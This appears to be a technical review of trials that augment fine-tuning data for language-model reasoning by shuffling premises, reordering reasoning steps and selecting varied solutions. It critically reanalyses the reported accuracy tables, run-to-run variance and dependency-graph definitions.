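| Model | Plain fine-tuning: original order | Plain fine-tuning: shuffled | Shuffled copies added: original order | Shuffled copies added: shuffled |
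|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 62.87% | 61.79% | 70.70% | 69.03% |
| Llama-2-13B | 54.90% | 52.90% | 63.09% | 62.57% |
| Mistral-7B | 44.24% | 44.47% | 58.67% | 58.41% |

All three models improved a lot, and by about the same amount on both kinds of test. Llama-3-8B gained 7.8 points on problems in their original order and 7.2 on shuffled ones, so the gap between its two scores widened slightly. Mistral-7B gained 14.4 and 13.9 points. Only Llama-2-13B gained more on shuffled problems, by 1.5 points.

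Greater robustness to order can't explain most of the improvement. After plain fine-tuning, the models lost at most 2 points when the premises were shuffled, so eliminating that loss could have added at most 2 points.

Yao and colleagues found a similar pattern on iGSM, a generator of more realistic arithmetic word problems whose dependency graphs don't have to be trees. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model scored 73.0% in solving order, 71.0% in random order and 72.1% in reverse. With MEND, it scored 84.1%, 82.8% and 84.4%. MEND again helped by 11 or 12 points, but there was almost no gap to close. (The paper's text says that the model was Llama-3.2-3B, while the table's caption says 1B.)

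Query augmentation appears to have two separate benefits. It closes the accuracy gap between orders when the training questions have a canonical order, as in the PromptBench problems, which is evidence of overfitting to order. It can also improve accuracy in every order, even when no such gap exists, but this improvement is not evidence of overfitting to order.

### More examples or more variety

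The second benefit could come from more training. Adding a shuffled copy of each problem doubles the dataset, so four passes through it involve twice as many updates. To test this, He and colleagues compared models trained on the two datasets after the same number of updates, at intervals up to 200 updates. The model trained with shuffled copies did better on both original and shuffled tests, and its lead grew as training continued. The results appear only in a graph, which doesn't identify the model or the dataset.

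This control is reasonable because, at any given point, both models have seen each problem about equally often, one in a single form and the other in two. The advantage therefore seems to come from variety. One likely reason is that a model with only about 1,000 examples can memorise which exact text goes with which label, and shuffling makes this harder. Other changes to the text that keep the label the same might work just as well, but neither trial compared shuffling with, for example, changing the names.

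The effect of more copies was less regular. On RuleTaker, He and colleagues added between one and five shuffled copies of every problem:

| Shuffled copies per problem | Test in original order | Test in shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.30% | 76.65% |
| 2 | 81.35% | 80.35% |
| 3 | 83.45% | 81.95% |
| 4 | 83.15% | 83.55% |
| 5 | 77.65% | 79.85% |

They conclude that a few copies help but too many do harm. The second and third copies each raised accuracy on problems in their original order, so it is hard to see why accuracy fell by 5.5 points with a fifth. The fall could reflect overfitting to a small set of problems after much more training, or it could be chance variation between runs.

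### How much the scores vary by chance

Other results from the same paper make an unlucky run plausible. The main experiment also tested one shuffled copy per problem on RuleTaker, and the three models scored 81.70%, 72.20% and 70.95% in original order. The closest of these is 4.4 points from the 77.30% in the table above, which is for an unnamed model. With 2,000 test problems, the choice of problems should rarely shift a score by more than about 2 points, so the rest of the gap probably comes from differences between training runs or an unreported difference in the set-up.

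The largest swings appear in an experiment on the degree of shuffling. He and colleagues sorted possible premise orders into ten groups by their Kendall tau with the original order and trained a separate model on copies from each group. If the degree of shuffling mattered, accuracy should change fairly smoothly from one group to the next. It didn't:

| Tau of the added copies | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B |
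|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 69.45% | 68.20% | 64.75% |
| −0.8 | 80.00% | 65.25% | 64.80% |
| −0.6 | 80.55% | 71.40% | 54.50% |
| −0.4 | 75.90% | 66.90% | 65.60% |
| −0.2 | 64.25% | 70.60% | 69.05% |
| 0.0 | 74.80% | 60.40% | 50.95% |
| 0.2 | 69.65% | 71.65% | 68.95% |
| 0.4 | 73.15% | 70.35% | 69.65% |
| 0.6 | 74.40% | 72.50% | 67.55% |
| 0.8 | 67.50% | 73.20% | 54.65% |
| Any (random shuffle) | 81.05% | 72.20% | 70.95% |

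These scores are for test problems in their original order. Llama-3-8B's score fell by almost 12 points between tau values of −0.4 and −0.2, then recovered most of the loss at 0.0. He and colleagues suggest that this model does better with negative values of tau and the other two with positive ones. Random variation between runs is a simpler explanation, and one score per setting isn't enough to rule it out.

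Mistral-7B's scores fall into two clusters. Seven of the ten groups scored between 64% and 70%, while the other three scored between 50% and 55%, close to the model's 54.55% before any fine-tuning. The model apparently failed to learn the task in those three runs. Its score after plain fine-tuning, 52.90%, is in the lower cluster. Mistral-7B's 18-point gain on RuleTaker, the largest for any model on that dataset, may therefore come mostly from comparing a successful run with a failed one. Plain fine-tuning also left the model at about chance on LogicNLI, where its gain was almost as large.

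At least one of the numbers is probably a copying error. For random shuffling, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B have the same scores as in the main experiment, but Llama-3-8B has 81.05% instead of 81.70%. Its scores on the original and shuffled tests, 81.05% and 78.80%, are identical to those in the main results for training on unshuffled reasoning chains.

The published version of the paper doesn't report repeated runs, random seeds or error bars. It adds tests on mathematics and on a larger model, but its main scores are the same as in the earlier preprint. Yao and colleagues average three seeds in their graphs comparing dataset sizes, but give single scores in their main tables. The lack of repeated runs matters much less for their central result, because differences of more than 70 points on three-step problems appeared in two models.

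In the tau experiment, the gap between orders is also more reliable than the scores, since it compares two scores from the same trained model. In all 30 runs with a particular range of tau, the gap stayed between −1.1 and 3.1 points, even though the accuracy of individual models varied by up to 19 points. For Llama-2-13B, the gap tended to be larger when the copies were closer to the original order, rising from 0.6 points at a tau of −1.0 to 2.6 at 0.8. Overfitting would be expected to produce this trend, but the other two models showed no clear trend.

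### Earlier work on varied questions

The idea that models need to see the same content in several forms predates these trials. In *Taken out of context* (2023), Berglund, Stickland and colleagues fine-tuned models on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as one that always replies in German, then tested whether the models could act like those chatbots without the descriptions in the prompt. The models succeeded only when the training data included many paraphrases of each description. As with the reversal curse, the models had to recall these facts from training, but the result showed early on that a model may struggle to use a fact in another setting when training repeats it in only one form.

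*MuggleMath* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) studied whether varied questions help beyond the source dataset. The researchers used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rewrite GSM8K problems in five ways: changing the numbers, introducing fractions or percentages, combining concepts, adding a condition and making the problem more complex. Unlike shuffling, these changes usually alter the answer, so GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 also had to write a new solution for each problem.

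Training with about 150,000 of the new problems, including several solutions to some questions, raised LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy on GSM8K from 50.0% to 74.0%. The new problems had almost no effect on MATH, a benchmark of harder competition-style problems. The model solved 9.4% of a sample of 500 MATH problems after training on the original GSM8K problems and then on MATH, and it solved the same share when the 150,000 examples were added to the first stage.

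Li and colleagues found a likely reason in the model's internal representations, where the new problems occupied much the same region as the original GSM8K problems, while most MATH problems lay elsewhere. The two benchmarks also require different mathematical knowledge, and rewriting grade-school problems would not supply what MATH requires. Training on new versions of MATH problems brought similarly little benefit on GSM8K.

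Premise shuffling doesn't seem to transfer far either. He and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on mathematics together with FOLIO, with and without shuffled copies of the FOLIO problems. With the shuffled copies, the model scored 65.81% on GSM8K instead of 65.28%, or about seven more correct answers out of 1,319, and 21.58% on MATH instead of 21.20%. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

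*MuggleMath* also compared adding new questions with adding more solutions to the same questions. Each doubling of the number of questions raised LLaMA-2-7B's GSM8K accuracy by about 6.8 points, within the range tested. More solutions helped at first, but the two 7-billion-parameter models stopped improving after about three solutions per new question. The solutions could differ in method, wording and step order at the same time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reordering the steps.

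## Trials of augmenting the reasoning chain

Chain augmentation gives a question additional solutions, which may put the same steps in another valid order or use a different method.

### Finding another valid order

A program can reorder a chain only if it knows which steps depend on which. He and colleagues get this information from a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Their procedure has five stages:

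1. GPT-4o-mini writes a chain, because the logic datasets supply only labels such as "true". The prompt contains the premises, a translation of them into formal logic, the correct label and two worked examples.
2. A second prompt asks the model to list the premises and earlier steps that each step uses.
3. A program turns these lists into a dependency graph.
4. The program finds the steps with no outstanding prerequisites, places one of them next and crosses it off the other steps' lists. It repeats this until no steps remain. Where several steps are ready, it follows every choice, which produces all the valid orders.
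5. The program picks one new order at random and renumbers the steps.

For the apples problem, Ana's step has no prerequisites, Ben's and Cem's steps each require Ana's, and Dia's requires both Ben's and Cem's. Once the program crosses off Ana's step, Ben's and Cem's are both ready, so it follows two branches, one starting with each. Dia's step comes last in both. One branch gives the original order, and the other gives the new chain: "Ana has 6. Cem has 2 × 6 = 12. Ben has 6 + 2 = 8. Dia has 8 + 12 = 20."

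He and colleagues define two steps as interchangeable if neither is on the other's list of prerequisites. This is too loose, because each list contains only the steps used directly. Suppose a solution works out numbers for Ana, Ben, Cem and Dia in that order, and Dia's total depends on Ana's number only through Ben's and Cem's. Ana isn't on Dia's list, so the definition allows their steps to be swapped, but Dia's total would then come before the numbers it depends on. Two steps can be swapped only if neither is an ancestor of the other, meaning that neither depends on the other directly or through other steps.

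Even when two steps are unrelated, exchanging them can break the order of the steps between them. In the paper's main example, step 1 stands alone, steps 2, 3 and 4 form a sequence, and step 5 uses steps 1 and 4. Steps 1 and 4 are unrelated, but exchanging them puts step 4 before step 3, which it depends on. The procedure avoids both problems because it places each step only after its direct prerequisites, and those only after theirs.

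The chain in that example was already flawed before it was reordered. It concludes that Jumbo isn't sleepy, which doesn't follow from the premises. They say that if Jumbo is sleepy, he is either a baby elephant or a mammal, and that if he is a living being, he isn't both an elephant and a mammal. He could still be a sleepy mammal of some other kind. The model was given the label "true" and may have written an argument to fit it. The reordering added another error. The third step now refers to a conflict with "step 3", because the steps were renumbered without updating the references in their text.

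### How much freedom the steps have

The Topological Freedom Index is the share of a chain's possible step orders that are valid, or equivalently the probability that a random shuffle of its steps is valid. He and colleagues report that the index was below 0.1 for about half of the chains in FOLIO, but above 0.9 for 44% of those in RuleTaker and 27% of those in LogicNLI.

The high scores are suspicious because a chain with any dependency can't score above 0.5. A single dependency rules out exactly half of all orders, since swapping the two steps turns each order that respects it into one that breaks it. Every chain above 0.9 must therefore score exactly 1, which explains why none of the datasets had scores between 0.6 and 0.9. It also means that 44% of RuleTaker's chains had no recorded dependencies.

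Some of these chains may have only one step, which gives an index of 1/1. In a longer chain, the last step normally uses earlier ones, so an index of 1 suggests that GPT-4o-mini missed a dependency. The prompt includes a warning that the prerequisite steps are "quite implicit". If a dependency is missing from the graph, the program can produce an invalid order and treat it as valid.

Low scores are hard to interpret too, because the index falls quickly as chains get longer. The 13-step calculation that Han and colleagues used has 1,056 valid orders but an index of less than one in a million. For augmentation, the number of valid orders matters more than the index. In the trial by He and colleagues, only 594 to 627 of the roughly 1,000 training problems in each dataset yielded a reordered chain, presumably because most of the others had just one valid order.

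### What reordering the steps achieved

He and colleagues used the same three models and datasets as in their premise-shuffling trials. They trained each model on the fixed chains alone, then on those chains plus one of three kinds of altered copy. These are averages over the three datasets, with the test premises in their original order and then shuffled:

| Added training examples | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B |
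|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.53% / 64.70% | 64.57% / 61.55% | 65.14% / 62.87% |
| Steps in another valid order | 68.58% / 67.45% | 66.25% / 62.97% | 68.12% / 67.42% |
| Steps in random order | 68.05% / 64.39% | 63.46% / 61.47% | 66.38% / 65.87% |
| Valid step order, premises also shuffled | 66.28% / 66.32% | 64.18% / 60.88% | 65.00% / 64.71% |

Valid reordering raised the averages by 1.4 to 4.6 points. It helped in eight of the nine model-dataset pairs. The exception was Llama-2-13B on RuleTaker, which lost 1.1 points on original premises and 2.4 on shuffled ones. Each gain is small compared with the variation between runs in the same paper, but if gains and losses were equally likely, eight or more gains out of nine would occur only about 2% of the time.

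The reordered copies also gave the models about 60% more examples. He and colleagues compared models after equal numbers of updates when testing premise shuffling, but not when testing step reordering. The randomly shuffled copies partly control for this because they add a similar amount of training. Mistral-7B gained 1.2 and 3.0 points from them, so some of its improvement may have come from extra training rather than from learning that steps can be reordered.

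Valid orders did better than random ones in all six averages, by 0.5 to 3.1 points. The largest single difference was on FOLIO with shuffled premises, where Llama-3-8B scored 7.64 points lower with random step orders than with valid ones. Random orders did the most harm on FOLIO overall, as expected from its low index. On RuleTaker, by contrast, many random orders break no recorded dependency.

Reordering longer chains seemed to help less. On LogicNLI, He and colleagues added reordered copies of 150 chains in each run, all with the same number of steps. Llama-3-8B scored 51.9% with three-step chains, 46.9% with four-step chains and 41.3% with five-step chains, compared with 42.2% without copies and 43.8% with copies of all 627 chains. Mistral-7B's scores followed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that complicated reorderings are harder to learn from, but GPT-4o-mini may also make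 more mistakes in longer chains. The experiment also didn't test unreordered copies of the 150 short chains.

The benefit may also transfer to mathematics. When Llama-3-8B trained on mathematics and FOLIO together, adding reordered FOLIO chains raised its GSM8K score from 65.28% to 68.16%, or about 38 more correct answers out of 1,319. Its MATH score rose from 21.20% to 22.56%. Both gains were larger than those from shuffled FOLIO premises, but the results come from single runs.

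None of these tests measured flexibility about step order. They shuffled the premises and then checked the answer, so a model could still have used the same step order whenever more than one was valid. The experimenters could have tested for flexibility by giving the models the start of an unfamiliar but valid chain, such as "Ana has 6. Cem has 12", and checking whether they could finish it.

### Shuffling premises and steps together

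Combining both kinds of variety usually did worse than reordering the steps alone, with lower results on 15 of the 18 scores for the three models. In an earlier version of the paper, He and colleagues suggested that aligning two changes at once was too difficult and that the extra variation might act as noise. In the published version, they attribute the difficulty to small models and add a test on Llama-3.3-70B.

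| Llama-3.3-70B, original / shuffled premises | FOLIO | RuleTaker | LogicNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps reordered | 80.30% / 78.08% | 79.90% / 80.00% | 51.05% / 49.65% |
| Premises and steps reordered | 78.82% / 79.80% | 83.95% / 82.65% | 52.00% / 51.40% |

He and colleagues describe this as a consistent improvement of 2% to 4% on most datasets, but the changes range from a loss of 1.48 points to a gain of 4.05, and only RuleTaker's gains exceed two points. The large model also did unexpectedly badly on RuleTaker with reordered steps alone. It scored 79.90% on original premises, compared with 84.60% for Llama-3-8B, so much of its gain could be recovery from a poor run.

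The explanation doesn't fit the smaller models well either. Llama-2-13B is the largest of the three, but it had the biggest losses on FOLIO, at 5.4 and 6.7 points, and it gained on RuleTaker. The comparison also mixes size with age, since Llama-3.3 is much newer than Llama-2. Ren and colleagues offer some independent support for the idea that capability matters. They found that long reasoning chains helped stronger models across many subjects but brought weaker models little benefit or made them worse, even at mathematics. However, they did not vary order.

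Robustness can also improve when accuracy drops. After combined shuffling, the average accuracy gap between original and shuffled premises was at most 0.3 points for Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.7 to 1.2 points with reordered steps alone. Llama-2-13B's gap stayed at 3.3. The added premise orders may therefore have made three of the four models less sensitive to premise order, while reducing the accuracy of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Repeated runs would show whether that reduction is real.

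### Several different solutions

A broader form of chain augmentation is to sample many solutions to each question and keep the correct ones. For the apples problem, one solution might calculate everyone's number in turn, while another might calculate Dia's number directly as three times Ana's plus 2, which gives 3 × 6 + 2 = 20. The two solutions use different methods and have different dependency graphs.

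Yuan and colleagues improved mathematical reasoning in 2023 by adding distinct correct solutions to each problem. As Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) point out in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, this increased both the amount and the variety of the data. To separate the two, later experiments held the number of training examples fixed.

Many solutions don't necessarily mean many methods. Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Path Divergence*, examined 1,600 mathematics problems with at least ten solutions each. For 58% of the problems, a language model judged that every solution used essentially the same strategy. They therefore selected solutions using a measure of difference. A model summarises each solution as three to five steps, and an embedding model turns each summary into a vector, so that summaries with similar meanings have similar vectors. For a shorter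 solution with step vectors *a₁ … aₘ* and a longer one with step vectors *b₁ … bₙ*,

difference = (1/*m*) · Σᵢ minⱼ (1 − cos(*aᵢ*, *bⱼ*))

The formula matches each step to its closest counterpart, wherever that counterpart appears in the other solution. Two solutions that differ only in whether Ben or Cem comes first would therefore have a difference of zero. Because the measure is designed to downplay step order, selecting solutions by it provides no direct evidence about overfitting to order.

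Ju and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 300 examples and tested it on the hardest problems in MATH-500. The measure could choose the problems with the most varied solutions, the most varied solutions to a given problem, or both:

| Training set | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 300 random problems, one solution each | 49.3% | 77.4% |
| 100 random problems, three random solutions | 49.1% | 77.2% |
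| 100 random problems, three varied solutions | 50.9% | 77.4% |
| 100 chosen problems, three random solutions | 49.8% | 78.4% |
| 100 chosen problems, three varied solutions | 52.6% | 79.3% |

Having three solutions per problem made no difference by itself. Choosing varied solutions to random problems raised the score by 1.9 points with one attempt, but by only 0.2 points with 16. The best result also required choosing suitable problems, so varied solutions alone can't explain the average gain of 2.8 points that Ju and colleagues report for 16 attempts across three benchmarks.

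Using more solutions without selecting among them didn't help either. Training on all 16 solutions to each of 225 problems, with the same number of updates, gave 47.2% and 77.8%. The training and test problems were all mathematics, so the experiment doesn't show out-of-distribution performance.

### Variety or quantity

The newest evidence on unfamiliar problems favours variety, with important conditions. Zhang and colleagues selected two equally large sets of correct solutions from the same pool, one with varied solutions and one with similar ones. They described each solution by the kinds of steps it contained, where those steps came, and which kinds followed which. Their measure therefore reflects order, but mixes it with method and sometimes wording. After SFT on one of the two sets, each model received the same reinforcement learning.

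After training on the varied set, OLMo3-7B's solve rate within eight attempts was 16.9 percentage points higher on a large collection of program-generated puzzles. This figure covers puzzle types that were left out of SFT but included in reinforcement learning. The varied model also did better on problems harder than any in either stage of training. Over the whole test, it solved 1,133 problems that the other model missed, and missed only 53 that the other solved. These results come from single runs.

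The comparison exaggerates the benefit a developer could expect, because the similar set came from one dense cluster of solutions, and ordinary random selection would be more varied. On three released datasets, selecting for variety beat random selection and several other methods by 1.2% to 10.8% in relative terms. The benefit didn't depend on mixing solutions from different models. When one model wrote every solution, the varied set still beat the similar one by 3.4 to 6.2 points over ten mathematics benchmarks.

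Varied training may help mainly by giving reinforcement learning more to work with. In the kind that Zhang and colleagues used, a model makes *G* attempts at a question and learns from the difference between right and wrong ones. If it solves the question with probability *p*, the chance of getting both is

P(mixed) = 1 − *pᴳ* − (1 − *p*)*ᴳ*

With eight attempts, increasing *p* from 1% to 10% raises this chance from about 8% to 57%. A separate pair of models was tested before reinforcement learning on 64 mathematics questions from the reinforcement learning training data. The model trained on varied solutions had mixed results on 35 questions, compared with 30 for the other model, but its average accuracy was slightly lower. The difference of five questions is small, and the lower accuracy suggests that varied solutions may not improve a model that receives only SFT.

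The variety of problems appears to matter less when the number of chains is fixed. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) compared 500 mathematics problems with 128 chains each to 16,000 problems with four chains each, and found almost identical average scores. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) found the same with 50 examples, whether they covered 10, 25 or 50 problems. A survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), concludes that careful selection generally matters more than quantity, and that fewer than 1,000 examples are often enough.

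These results seem to conflict with *MuggleMath*, where new questions kept helping after extra solutions had stopped helping. But *MuggleMath* let the dataset grow and used older models that had much more mathematics to learn. Hou and colleagues found that extra chains improved SFT on unfamiliar tasks, but they increased quantity and variety together. Finding no benefit from more problems of the same form is also little evidence of whether problems in a new form would help. Yao and colleagues saw almost no improvement on shuffled questions when they added reordered chains, but adding shuffled questions nearly closed the gap.

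### Costs and errors

Premises are easy to shuffle if they can appear in any order, since a program can do it and keep the existing reasoning chain. Reordering the steps takes more work when their dependencies are unknown. He and colleagues needed two GPT-4o-mini requests for each FOLIO problem and three for each problem in the other datasets to translate the premises, write the chain and list its dependencies. If a program generated the problems, the dependency graph is already available, and reordering the steps takes almost no extra work.

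Sampling new solutions usually takes the most computation, because a model has to write every chain in full, including those that the filter then rejects. Selecting solutions can also take a long time. The method of Ju and colleagues takes about 1.68 seconds per solution, so processing all 850,000 solutions in their source dataset would take more than 16 days. Zhang and colleagues use fixed rules instead of a language model and can process about 2.1 million solutions in three hours on one computing node without GPUs.

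Premise shuffling and step reordering also typically fail in different ways. A bad premise shuffle changes what the question means, as in the popcorn problem, and leaves a correct chain attached to the wrong question. Step reordering fails when a dependency is missing, because the program can then put a result before the step that produces it. An invented dependency does much less harm because it only removes some valid orders, so it is safer to record a doubtful dependency than to leave it out.

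Sampling solutions doesn't require a dependency graph, but filtering them by final answer can keep some with incorrect reasoning. The risk is greatest for true-or-false questions, where a guessed answer passes the filter about half the time.
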